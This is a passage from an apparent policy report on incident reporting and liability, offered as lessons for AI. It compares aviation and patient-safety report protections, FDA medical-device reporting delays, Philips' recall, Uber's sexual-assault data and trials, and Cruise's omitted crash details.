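In the model, protecting firms that investigate without requiring them to fix what they find can leave society worse off. Suppose a law protects any firm that investigates, and so lowers *b*. In the main example, the firm will look only if *b* falls below 0.2, but at that level a $5m fix saves less than $5m in compensation. The firm would therefore look to gain the protection, then leave the fault in place. Society would lose $11m on average, $1m more than if the firm had never looked. If the law instead gave immunity only to firms that fixed what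 they found, the firm would look and fix.

Aviation has the best-known system of protected reports. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

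The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA began running the programme in 1976. NASA removes names before it adds a report to the database. A pilot who files within ten days can also avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for a crime or an accident. The programme received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now receives several thousand a month, with a total of more than two million.

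This growth suggests that protection helps, but flights also increased and electronic forms made reporting easier. Some pilots probably file to avoid the penalty because they think an air traffic controller has already noticed their mistake. Denmark provides a clearer comparison. After a 2001 law made reports by its air traffic controllers confidential and free from punishment, the number of reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so protection may not explain the whole increase.

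Both systems mainly protect individuals from punishment, so they are weaker evidence about companies that fear lawsuits. US courts have disagreed on whether airlines must hand over their confidential safety reports. A federal court protected American Airlines' reports after a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, but another refused to protect Comair's after a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky. Airline reporting programmes remain common despite this uncertainty, which suggests that protection from employers and the FAA may matter more to pilots than protection from civil courts.

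US patient-safety law is a closer test because it directly limits what plaintiffs can obtain. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send reports and analyses to patient safety organisations, and courts generally cannot order their release. The protection does not cover the patient's chart or other original records. In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with one of these organisations, and that nearly all of those hospitals found doing so valuable.

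That suggests hospitals like the arrangement, but it does not show how many more failures they report because of it. Hospitals' own systems still missed half of patient harm events more than a decade after the Act. Legal protection does not widen narrow reporting rules or help staff recognise harm. A nurse who doesn't realise that the assistant caused an overdose won't report it, even on a confidential form.

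The Act also fits AI poorly because it protects healthcare providers but not software developers, so a hospital's analysis of the morphine overdose could be confidential while the developer's would not be. Federal rules let hospitals share protected material with makers of regulated medical devices, but contain no similar provision for the developer of a general chatbot. The hospital could still send the developer the original prompt and answer, since those are not protected.

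### What protection takes from victims

Victims may need the documents that such laws protect. If the law protected another hospital's earlier report of a tenfold dose, for example, the parents might be unable to prove in their failure-to-warn claim that the developer knew about the danger. Protection would then reduce what victims recover from careless firms as well as careful ones, and firms would have less reason to avoid causing harm.

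In 2004, Florida voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of medical mistakes. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the family of a woman who had suffered a severe brain injury asked for such records, and the hospital argued that the federal patient-safety law protected some of them from disclosure. The Florida Supreme Court ruled for the family, holding that a hospital could not make reports confidential under the federal law if state law already required the hospital to keep those records.

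Immunity can still leave victims better off as a group. In the main example, a firm that does not look for faults causes $10m of harm on average and pays $3m, leaving victims with $7m of uncompensated losses. If immunity led the firm to find and fix the fault, the harm would fall to $5m. Victims would lose less in total, but anyone still injured would receive nothing. Society could correct this with a compensation fund, which is the "net" in Haykel's title.

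Disclosing faults may also cost firms less than they fear. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. New claims later fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell by about two-thirds. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not have caused the whole decline, but it does not seem to have caused the large increase in lawsuits that many hospitals expected.

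A sensible law would treat the facts of a failure differently from the firm's later analysis of it. The prompt, the answer, the model version and the dates of earlier complaints should remain available to victims, who need them to prove what happened. The law could protect an engineer's frank discussion of why the model failed, if the company fixed the fault and warned its customers. Similarly, US evidence rules already generally bar plaintiffs from using repairs to prove that a company was at fault. Companies would still have some reason to avoid learning about faults, since the dates of complaints would show when they learned of the danger. But a company that had received those complaints and done nothing should have to pay more.

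## Medical devices: what mandatory reporting by makers and hospitals has achieved

Since 1984, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required makers of medical devices to report failures, and Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990. These rules apply to AI only when it is a medical device or part of one. They would cover an infusion pump with faulty dosing software, but not a general chatbot that a nurse asks about a dose.

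### From the ward to the regulator

Suppose a pump shows 1.2 milligrams of morphine on its screen but delivers 12, and the child needs emergency treatment. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists who must report such events, and to whom:

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction that injured nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | FDA, within 30 days | FDA, within 30 days | FDA, within 30 days, if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone |
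| Importer | FDA and manufacturer, within 30 days | FDA and manufacturer, within 30 days | Manufacturer, within 30 days, under the same condition |
| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | FDA and manufacturer, within 10 working days | Manufacturer, within 10 working days (FDA if the manufacturer is unknown) | No duty |

The deadlines run from the day the organisation becomes aware of the event. A manufacturer has only five working days to report if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Patients and individual clinicians may report but do not have to.

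Because the child survived, the hospital must tell the pump's maker but not the FDA. The maker then has 30 days to report to the FDA. Even if both meet their deadlines, the FDA may first hear of the overdose about six weeks after the hospital recognised it. If a nurse had noticed the fast flow and stopped the pump in time, the hospital would not have had to tell anyone.

A hospital that sees one overdose from a pump will probably suspect a typing mistake. The maker can recognise a pattern because it hears from every hospital that bought the pump, can examine the returned device, and knows what changed in the latest software. The FDA requires the maker to keep a file of complaints, including spoken ones, and to check whether each is reportable. The maker therefore also decides which complaints the regulator sees.

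Manufacturers file more than 95% of the reports in the FDA's public database, according to Schneider's *Study* (2025). This is partly because the rules direct most injury reports to the maker first, and partly because hospital staff often don't report incidents. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had encountered a harmful event involving a device, while about 17% had ever reported one. The surveys varied widely, so these are rough averages. Interviews in *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents* suggest that incidents go unreported partly because hospitals and device companies often deal with each other informally and are not always sure who is responsible for what.

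The public database is called MAUDE. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns readers not to calculate failure rates from it, because many events go unreported and the reports do not show how often each device is used. It also explains that a report is not an admission, so the pump's maker can report the overdose and still deny in court that the pump caused it, which removes one reason not to report.

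In March 2026 the FDA launched AEMS, a combined adverse event system for all the products it regulates, and planned for it to replace MAUDE by the end of May. In mid-July, *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still described MAUDE as updated monthly. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) says that the new system leaves the duty to report unchanged, but expects its search and charting tools to help plaintiffs' lawyers look for patterns. This may benefit victims, but it also makes each report a little more costly for the company that files it.

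### How late the reports arrive

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, tested whether makers meet the 30-day deadline. For every initial manufacturer report that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022, about 4.4 million from 3,028 companies, they compared the date the maker said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

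| Time between the two dates | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The late reports included 1,004 deaths and 198,051 injuries. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the press release for the study, says makers failed to submit over 1.2 million reports by the deadline. More than half of those reports had unusable dates, so some may have been on time. Among reports with usable dates, 16% were late. The share was higher for the riskiest class of device (22.4%) than for the least risky (6.9%).

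Three companies sent more than half of the late reports. Becton Dickinson (BD) sent 25.2%, Medtronic 19.5% and Dentsply 10.1%. BD's infusion pumps were among the devices with the most late reports.

BD told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of its service records, not from customer complaints. After an FDA inspection in March 2020, the company said, it searched 2 million records dating from 2018 and found events that it should have reported. As with some of Tesla's late crash reports, the company had the evidence long before anyone there recognised it. A maker that searches its old records therefore looks worse in this study than one that never does.

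Late reports also tend to arrive in batches. Schneider describes one glucose monitor that accounted for 7% of all the late reports. Its maker had been sending reports on time at a steady rate, then sent all the late ones in the month it announced a recall. Anyone watching the database for early signs of trouble would have seen the problem only when the company was already acting on it. Everhart told the Association of Health Care Journalists that this pattern suggests makers may be holding on to information, though perhaps not "in a nefarious way".

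The study measures lateness, so it cannot count failures that nobody reported, including any that a maker wrongly decided it didn't have to report. Makers supply the dates themselves, and the database doesn't mark which events had the shorter five-day deadline, so some reports that the study counts as on time may have been late.

Still, prompt reporting is feasible on a very large scale. Makers sent more than 3 million reports on time in 40 months, and about two-thirds of all reports concerned malfunctions, not deaths or injuries. Everhart and colleagues recommend that the FDA enforce the deadline, refuse electronic reports that lack the date on which the maker learned of the event, and publish the names of companies that are often late. They also want regulators to search health records for device problems instead of waiting for reports. Refusing reports that lack the date would cost the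 least, and would show whether the 15.5% includes many more late reports.

### Summary reports that the public could not see

For about two decades, the FDA's alternative summary reporting programme let some makers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of a separate report for each event. There is a reasonable case for this, since regulators learn little from reading each of thousands of nearly identical reports about a known problem. But the spreadsheets did not appear in the public database.

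Kaiser Health News reported in March 2019 that makers of surgical staplers had publicly submitted 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden files. A surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing a stapler would have seen less than 1% of the reports the FDA had. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old reports as downloadable files, but a search of MAUDE may still miss them.

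A separate programme, begun in 2018, lets makers of many devices summarise malfunctions every quarter, and the FDA publishes those summaries. Kenner (2026) reports in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* that the agency has also continued to grant exemptions without making them public. Kenner describes a BMJ study from November 2026 that found many summary reports nearly useless. In 57% of them, the maker had chosen a code meaning that it had found no problem with the device or its use, and 38% gave the device problem as "insufficient information". In 11%, the maker wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events.

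That undercount is small compared with the more than one million reports the FDA receives each year. The vague codes are a more serious fault, because summaries make sense only for problems that everyone already understands. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 552 of 903 AI devices were eligible for summary malfunction reporting. Few people yet understand how those devices fail, so their makers have a weaker case for sending summaries.

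### Philips and the crumbling foam

In June 2021 the Dutch company Philips recalled millions of ventilators and breathing machines for people with sleep apnoea, and the total eventually passed 15 million. The machines' noise-reducing foam could break down, and patients might inhale the particles or gases. According to MedTech Dive, journalists at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica later discovered that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports, dating back to about 2010, before it told the FDA.

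According to the FDA, Philips submitted 30 reports that it linked to the foam between 2011 and April 2021. From then until the end of 2023, the agency received more than 116,000, including 561 that mentioned a death. Publicity and lawsuits must account for much of that increase, and a report does not show that the foam caused the illness. Philips said it had assessed the earlier complaints case by case and recognised their significance only in early 2021. It later concluded from tests that serious harm was unlikely for most users, but the FDA considered those tests inadequate.

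Patients could hardly have detected this fault. Someone who found black specks in a breathing tube might have cleaned it and kept using it, and someone who developed cancer years later would have had no reason to suspect the machine. Only Philips could put the complaints together. But a company that assesses each complaint separately can dismiss every one as an isolated case, so a reporting duty triggered by single events may fail even if nobody decides to hide a pattern.

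In 2024 Philips agreed to pay $1.1 billion to settle US claims for injuries and medical monitoring, without admitting fault. The risk of such a payout had not been enough to make Philips report earlier. This fits the incentive model in the previous section, in which a company expects to pay little as long as victims can't connect their illness to its product.

### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

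Even victims who make that connection may be unable to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled eight to one against Charles Riegel, whose artery was being treated for heart disease when a Medtronic balloon catheter burst inside it. He had argued under New York law that Medtronic designed and labelled the catheter badly. But the catheter had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, and a federal statute bars states from imposing safety requirements that differ from the FDA's or add to them. A jury's verdict that the approved design was unsafe would have imposed such a requirement.

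The ruling still allowed claims in which state law requires the same thing as federal law. But in an earlier case, *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the court had held that people can't sue a company simply for deceiving the FDA, because policing such fraud is the agency's job. A victim therefore has to find a duty that the maker owed under both state and federal law.

Patients can sometimes sue a manufacturer for failing to report a danger to the FDA. Richard Stengel became paralysed after treatment with an implanted Medtronic pump that delivered pain medicine to his spine. He alleged that the company learned of the danger after the FDA approved the pump and did not report it. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), a federal appeals court in San Francisco let the claim proceed, reasoning that Arizona law already required manufacturers to warn of known dangers and that a report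 to the FDA could be a way of warning doctors.

Courts are divided on such claims. A federal appeals court in New Orleans allowed a similar claim in 2011, but another in Atlanta rejected one in 2017. In 2018, in *Conklin v. Medtronic*, the Arizona Supreme Court held that state law recognises no such claim, because the FDA has no obligation to pass the reports on to patients. That removed the basis for *Stengel* in Arizona, where the case arose, although the argument remains available elsewhere.

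Where courts accept the claim, the victim still has to prove that a timely report would have changed the treatment. Stengel, for example, would have needed evidence that the FDA would have published the report or issued a warning, and that his doctors would then have acted differently. This is hard to prove because the FDA receives more than a million reports a year and few doctors search them.

These claims give makers of approved devices a financial reason to report problems they know about, but not to look for others. The claims would be most useful in a case like Philips', where complaints had accumulated in the company's own files. But Philips' machines had gone through 510(k) clearance, a less demanding review that mainly checks whether a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Riegel* does not protect cleared devices in the same way, because the Supreme Court had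 held in 1996 that clearance does not generally block state claims over a device's design. Most AI devices also reach the market through clearance, so their makers are more exposed to ordinary product claims than the maker of an implanted pump.

### Few reports about AI devices

By December 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,357 devices that use AI, but researchers had tested only three for their effect on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital (Lunde, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). Because there is so little evidence from before these devices went on sale, reports made afterwards matter a lot.

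*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 cleared AI devices to only 943 reports between 2010 and 2023. A machine that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose monitor that works with a phone together accounted for 594 of these reports. Babic and colleagues caution that these two products may not be less safe than the others, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

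The low total could mean that AI devices rarely cause harm, that hospitals use many of them very little, or that people don't recognise the failures. If a program that reads scans misses a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, the case looks like an ordinary human error. Doctors who find a program unhelpful may also stop paying attention to it without filing a report.

The existing reports are also hard to interpret. Two of the 943 recorded deaths, but in both cases the person who contacted the company had not blamed the glucose monitor. In another, software for assessing blood flow to the heart appeared to have missed a serious problem, until the maker traced the mistake to one of its human analysts. Important details are often missing:

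| Information missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the person reporting was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |

Ren and colleagues searched for 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing for 826 of them. Yet 22 of those 826 had been recalled, accounting for about half of the 43 recalls in the whole sample. An empty search result is therefore poor evidence that an AI device works well. Some reports may have been filed under a different product name, and some makers may have found the fault in their own tests before it hurt anyone.

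Among recalled devices with a recorded problem, the most common problems were with how people used the device, followed closely by faults in the software and in its output. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, in which 16% described actual harm and only 4% a near miss. Near misses are probably much more common than that, but hospitals have no duty to report them.

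### Software versions and gradual loss of accuracy

Suppose a fracture-detection program gets worse after an update. To find the cause, an investigator needs to know which version made each mistake. MAUDE's public fields include the model, catalogue and lot numbers, but have no separate field for the software version. A maker can include the version in the device's identification number or mention it in the written account, but an analyst can't count on finding it there.

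This is common, because 44.9% of the radiology AI devices in another study that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite had received new software versions. If the maker hosts the program, it can work out the version from the date of the event, if the report gives the date. If hospitals install updates themselves, the date is not enough, because two hospitals may be running different versions on the same day.

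The codes for describing a fault are not much more helpful. The FDA's open data (openFDA) for May to September 2026 contain 9,388 uses of the code "Computer Software Problem" across all devices, and 14,605 uses of a code meaning that no suitable code was available. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* reports that device naming systems also lack codes for AI, so its researchers had to pick out the relevant reports partly by hand.

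A new field on the report form could solve the version problem, but it wouldn't help detect a slow decline in accuracy. A model may become less accurate because a hospital starts to treat different patients, or because the relationship between symptoms and disease changes. Each answer may still look reasonable on its own. Babic and colleagues describe a program that estimates an 80% chance of disease. If one patient is healthy, the estimate may still have been reasonable. But if the program gives 100 patients the same estimate and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong. An event report can't reveal this because it describes only one patient.

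Finding such a decline requires comparing the model's predictions with the eventual diagnoses of many patients over time. A health system that keeps both records can do this. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite researchers who found that a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration had produced more false alarms over the years. The maker of a sold device usually has neither record unless hospitals share them, and even the operator of a hosted service sees only the predictions.

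Babic and colleagues propose that makers report quarterly on checks of a model's performance and on significant changes to its training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use it. That would suit a company that updates its model and knows its customers, but it would work less well when the change happens inside a hospital and the maker doesn't hear about it, for example when the hospital opens a clinic for older patients. The FDA would then need the hospital to send regular figures comparing the model's answers with the final diagnoses, but current rules require hospitals to report only deaths and serious injuries.

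## Ride-hail: a service that holds the record of its own failures

The maker of a medical device often learns of a failure only if a hospital reports it. Uber, the largest US ride-hail company, arranges every trip on its own servers, and passengers report assaults directly to it. It can therefore hold records of both the trip and the harm, which few AI developers can. What Uber told others often differed greatly from what it knew.

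### What Uber can see

Uber knows who is in the car, where and when the trip began, and the route. When its RideCheck feature detects a long stop, an unexpected route or a possible crash, it sends a message to both driver and passenger. According to Uber's *2021-2022 US Safety Report*, staff who handle an incident can collect location data, timestamps, messages sent through the app, and any photos or video. They can also check for earlier complaints about the same person.

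Uber usually cannot see inside the car. Passengers and drivers can record audio, and drivers in many states can record video on their phones. The app encrypts these recordings, and Uber can open them only if someone submits them with a report. Passengers also rate only about 46% of trips, according to an Uber estimate cited in a letter to the company from the US congresswoman Debbie Dingell (2026).

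Uber also estimates risk before a trip starts, using a tool called Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch (S-RAD). *Uber's record on safety is clear*, by Uber's head of safety for the Americas, Hannah Nilles (2025), gives the example of a new customer who requests a late-night trip from an area full of bars. The tool may favour a driver with a good record on such trips. Uber estimates that S-RAD has reduced the rate of sexual assault and misconduct reports by 10%.

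Accounts differ on how closely Uber looks at minor complaints. Uber says in its safety report that specialised teams review every potential safety report. Dingell, citing The New York Times, writes that employees typically do not investigate complaints Uber considers less serious, and that drivers can ignore the warnings and training they receive. Both accounts could be true, since an employee can read and classify a complaint without contacting anyone. But five complaints from different passengers about a driver's remarks on their looks may be a warning, even if one such complaint reveals little. Nilles says Uber bans people after multiple reports, even of less serious behaviour. But Engadget's *Uber received 400,000 reports of sexual misconduct from 2017 to 2022* describes several cases from the Times investigation in which Uber kept drivers with a recorded pattern of inappropriate behaviour,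 who then assaulted passengers.

### Two counts of different things

The Times investigation, published in August 2025, drew on sealed court records showing that 400,181 US trips between 2017 and 2022 had led to reports of sexual assault or misconduct. Uber had published 12,522 reports for the same years.

| | Figure in the court records | Figure Uber published |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 400,181 | 12,522 |
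| What it counts | Trips that led to a report | Reported incidents |
| Behaviour included | Sexual assault and misconduct, from rape to flirting and staring | The five most serious of 21 categories: completed or attempted rape, and certain kinds of touching and kissing without consent |
| Checks | Mostly unaudited | Uber's own review, with an outside organisation checking how it classified reports |

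Nilles told the Times that about 75% of the larger figure was less serious, such as flirting or comments about someone's appearance. She also says that some passengers make false reports to get a refund, so the difference between these totals is not a count of concealed assaults. Uber provided 6.3 billion US trips in those years, she says, which works out at about one trip with a report in every 15,700. In 2021 and 2022, 31% of the published reports were against passengers.

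Even after Uber's reply, about 100,000 trips still have reports of something more serious, eight times the published number. Some of those reports may be false or in the wrong category, but the published categories also omit some alarming behaviour. *Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026), by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, explains that the other 16 categories range from verbal threats of sexual assault to flirting and staring. Uber told GAO that these categories are more subjective and harder to apply consistently, which is a good reason to omit staring but a weak reason to omit threats.

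Uber's main competitor, Lyft, published its remaining categories in May 2026. For 2021 and 2022, it received 1,752 reports in the five most serious categories and 75,693 others, including 6,720 of other kinds of sexual assault. The five categories made up about 2% of Lyft's total, compared with 3% of Uber's, so the size of Uber's gap is not unusual. A company can also publish the less certain categories separately, as Lyft did, so that threats are neither left out nor counted together with flirting.

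Even the narrower figures are useful. Uber points out that the rate of reports in the five categories fell by 44% between 2017–18 and 2021–22, but its table shows that the rate for completed rape hardly changed, at about one report in 5 million trips. Changes in victims' willingness to report can also affect these rates. When Uber released its first figures, an adviser on the study told Fortune (2019) that an increase would be a good sign, because it would mean victims trusted the company to take them seriously.

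### How outsiders found out

No federal rule requires ride-hail companies to collect or report data on assaults. Uber published its first safety report voluntarily in December 2019. On its page about the reports, Uber says most companies don't share such data because it "can invite negative attention". Uber also says there that it takes no position on whether any reported incident happened, so it can publish a count without conceding any passenger's claim.

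A Washington Post investigation in September 2019 had already found that Uber told the special-unit investigators who handled these reports to put the company's interests first (cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019).

After the first safety report, California's utilities regulator, which licenses ride-hail companies, demanded details of the incidents in its state, including contact details for witnesses. Uber refused on the grounds of victims' privacy, even after the regulator offered to keep the answers confidential. Inter Press Service's *Why Rideshare Assaults Remain a National Emergency* reports that the regulator fined Uber $59 million and later reduced this to a $9 million settlement. Under the settlement, Uber agreed to supply data that did not identify victims. Its privacy objection was reasonable, because someone who reports a rape to Uber has not agreed to a call from a state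 official. But the objection hardly applied to the date and type of each incident or to Uber's response, so the two sides could probably have reached this compromise much earlier.

The public learned the larger total only because a newspaper saw sealed records from lawsuits against Uber. In 2018 the company stopped requiring passengers to take individual sexual assault claims to private arbitration, and Nilles says it knew this could lead to mass lawsuits. The plaintiffs' lawyers could then obtain internal records through discovery, but they were not free to publish them. In February 2026 a federal judge ordered one lawyer to pay Uber $30,000 for disclosing its confidential information in other lawsuits, according to Law360's *In re*.

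Outsiders still depend on the companies for data on later years. Uber and Lyft declined to give GAO unpublished figures for 2023 to 2025. Uber said it first had to check the data's quality, and it plans to publish its next report by the end of 2026. Police records are a poor substitute. In Los Angeles, GAO could identify only 51 sexual assaults between 2021 and 2023 with a ride-hail driver as victim or suspect, partly because officers do not have to record whether a ride-hail driver was involved.

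Investors have now added some pressure to disclose. Jezebel's *New Lawsuit Accuses Uber of Deliberately Downplaying Its Sexual Assault Problem* covers a July 2026 case in which three pension funds allege that executives minimised the figures to earn bonuses tied to safety. No court has ruled on the allegations, but if such claims succeed, a company that fears lawsuits from victims will also have to consider lawsuits from shareholders who say it hid the problem.

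### The complaints passengers do not see

When Uber assigns a driver, the app shows the passenger the driver's name, photo, car and star rating, but not whether earlier passengers have accused the driver of sexual misconduct. Several plaintiffs in the federal cases called this selective disclosure fraudulent. One of them, Jaylynn Dean, alleged that the app had described her driver as a father who used to work at a domestic violence shelter.

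Uber argued that nobody would mistake a driver's average rating for a full appraisal. In a July 2025 order, Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the claims about complaints against drivers continue. He reasoned that passengers might expect the driver information to include relevant negative information because Uber had promoted it as a safety feature. He dismissed one plaintiff's claim about her driver's criminal record because publishing the background check results would have broken federal law.

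The order also notes Uber's explanation that it withheld criminal records and complaint histories because it feared civil liability. Breyer did not decide whether this was true and left the question of Uber's intent to a jury. The order does not specify whose lawsuits Uber feared. A driver might sue over a false accusation that cost him work. An injured passenger might use a displayed complaint to prove that Uber knew of the danger, but she could obtain the same complaint from Uber's files through discovery. Hiding the complaint therefore gives Uber little protection against that kind of claim, and it deprives passengers of a reason to cancel the ride.

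In the earlier model of incentives, a firm avoids looking for faults because knowing about them raises what it may have to pay. Uber receives complaints whether it looks for them or not. Fear of liability affects what such a company tells others more than what it learns.

Uber could make more use of complaints without disclosing them. According to Dingell, Uber's service for teenagers excludes drivers with any report of sexual misconduct. Extending that rule to rides for adults would remove some innocent drivers and could leave people waiting longer outside bars at night. Excluding drivers only after similar complaints from several unconnected passengers would reduce both problems.

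### A risk score of 0.81

Dean was 19 when she took an Uber to her hotel in Arizona in November 2023. She alleged that the driver stopped partway, got into the back seat and raped her (Grantham-Philips and Golden, 2026, *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million after being found liable*). According to JURIST's *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million in bellwether sexual assault case*, evidence at the trial showed that Uber's software had given the trip a risk score of 0.81 out of 1, and that Uber had sent the driver without warning her.

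In 2021 and 2022, Uber received a report in its five published categories about once in every 700,000 trips. Even if a high score meant 50 times the average risk, the chance of a report would be only one in 14,000, so a score of 0.81 cannot mean an 81% chance of assault. Nilles argues that S-RAD cannot predict individual assaults, and that blocking every riskier trip would leave people stranded or encourage them to drive drunk. That is a fair argument against refusing the trip, but Uber could have looked for another driver or suggested that Dean turn on audio recording.

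Dean's lawyers used internal documents to argue that Uber had been negligent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Trial Loss Shows Competing Liability Paths in Assault Suits*. She also claimed a design defect, though Breyer had ruled before the verdict that the pairing algorithm itself was a service, not a product. In February 2026 the jury rejected both claims but awarded her $8.5 million because it found that the driver was Uber's "apparent agent". Under this doctrine, a company is liable for a contractor's acts if its own conduct leads customers to reasonably believe that the contractor works on its behalf. Dean had asked for $144 million, including $120 million in punitive damages, but the jury awarded no punitive damages. Uber said it would appeal.

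### What the other trials decided

| Trial | Result | Award |
|---|---|---|
| California state court, September 2025 | Uber was negligent, but its negligence was not a substantial factor in the harm | None |
| Federal case in Arizona, February 2026 | The driver was Uber's apparent agent; the jury rejected negligence and design defect | $8.5 million |
| Federal case in North Carolina, April 2026 | The driver committed battery | $5,000 |
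| Federal case in Texas, due to start on 30 September 2026 | Uber settled before opening statements | No verdict |

The California case was the first of more than 500 in that state's courts to reach trial, according to Carrier Management (2025). The jury found that Uber had been negligent about safety, but did not find that this negligence had led to the assault. Internal records may not help a plaintiff prove that link, because they show what the company knew rather than whether a different decision would have prevented the harm.

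The $5,000 award that Breyer entered on 20 April (*Judgment*, 2026) is a poor guide to the value of other claims. Verus, a company that supports law firms in mass litigation, reports that Uber had chosen that case for trial (*Updates From the Consolidated MDL*, 2026). Uber's lead lawyer nevertheless said the verdicts had dampened "unrealistic expectations" of large settlements (Bloomberg Government, *Uber Unfazed by Sexual Assault Trial Verdicts*, 2026).

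By July, nearly 4,000 federal lawsuits were pending. Breyer said the verdicts had not given clear guidance on whether Uber was negligent, and asked for more test cases. The Texas trial might have provided clearer guidance. A court had already convicted the driver and sentenced him to 11 years in prison, so the jury could have concentrated on Uber's conduct. *Uber Settles Background Check Sexual Assault Case* (PR Newswire, 2026), a statement by the plaintiffs' lawyers, says Uber settled less than 48 hours after jury selection. Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial* also reports the settlement. The settlement spared the woman a trial, but it also meant that no jury would publicly assess the evidence about Uber's background checks.

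Like strict liability, the apparent-agency verdict makes Uber pay whether or not it knew the driver was dangerous. Uber therefore has less to fear from its own records and would save money by preventing assaults. In September 2026 an arbitrator used similar reasoning in a fatal road accident, rejecting Uber's argument that it is only a technology platform and awarding $40 million to the parents of a 23-year-old woman, according to Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver's negligence* (2026). But neither decision establishes what a company should do when its software gives a trip a high risk score.

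### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Uber's safety reports are voluntary, so leaving out 16 categories did not break a federal reporting rule. But Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was required to report when one of its cars injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit her first and threw her into the path of the driverless robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

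Cruise's staff had video of the dragging within hours. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for the company, found that more than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise met regulators the next day. Staff planned to let the full video show officials what had happened, but connection problems interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's written crash report to NHTSA left it out too. California's motor vehicle department said it first heard of the dragging from another government agency.

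Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and hostility toward regulators, but did not find that Cruise's staff had set out to deceive them. Cruise later admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation.

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California's motor vehicle department, October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
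| California's utilities regulator, June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Justice Department, November 2024 | $500,000 |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, very little for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits was a much more serious penalty. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, although it also cited growing competition and the cost of expanding. A regulator that can suspend an operator's permit therefore has a strong way to enforce honest reporting, but developers of general AI models usually need no such permit.

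### Where the comparison with AI breaks

A human driver commits the assault in the Uber cases. Police can arrest him and Uber can ban him, but removing one driver does not change how the others behave. An AI model has the same faults in every hospital that uses it, so a complaint about a model can reveal more than a complaint about a driver. AI operators therefore have a stronger reason than Uber to investigate minor complaints.

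The driver also matters legally. Dean won because the jury held Uber responsible for another person's act. A model is not a legal person, so the parents of the child who received the overdose probably could not call it the developer's apparent agent. They could argue instead that the model's answer was the developer's own statement. A Canadian tribunal took that view in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the airline's website chatbot was responsible for its own words. But in the United States the parents would generally still have to prove negligence or a defect, and Dean lost those claims.

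Victims of assault also usually know that someone has harmed them, and often who did it. When Uber undercounts assaults, it is probably because many victims decide not to report them, so an easier and more trusted way to report would help. A patient who receives a wrong dose, however, may not know that anyone consulted an AI system, so even an excellent reporting form could miss the case.

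## Who must report an AI incident under each deployment mode

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that requires some AI companies to report some failures to a government. Whether a company must report a failure depends mainly on what the system is for, how powerful the model is and what the company knows. None of the three laws would reliably lead to a report of the tenfold morphine dose.

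### Four duties compared

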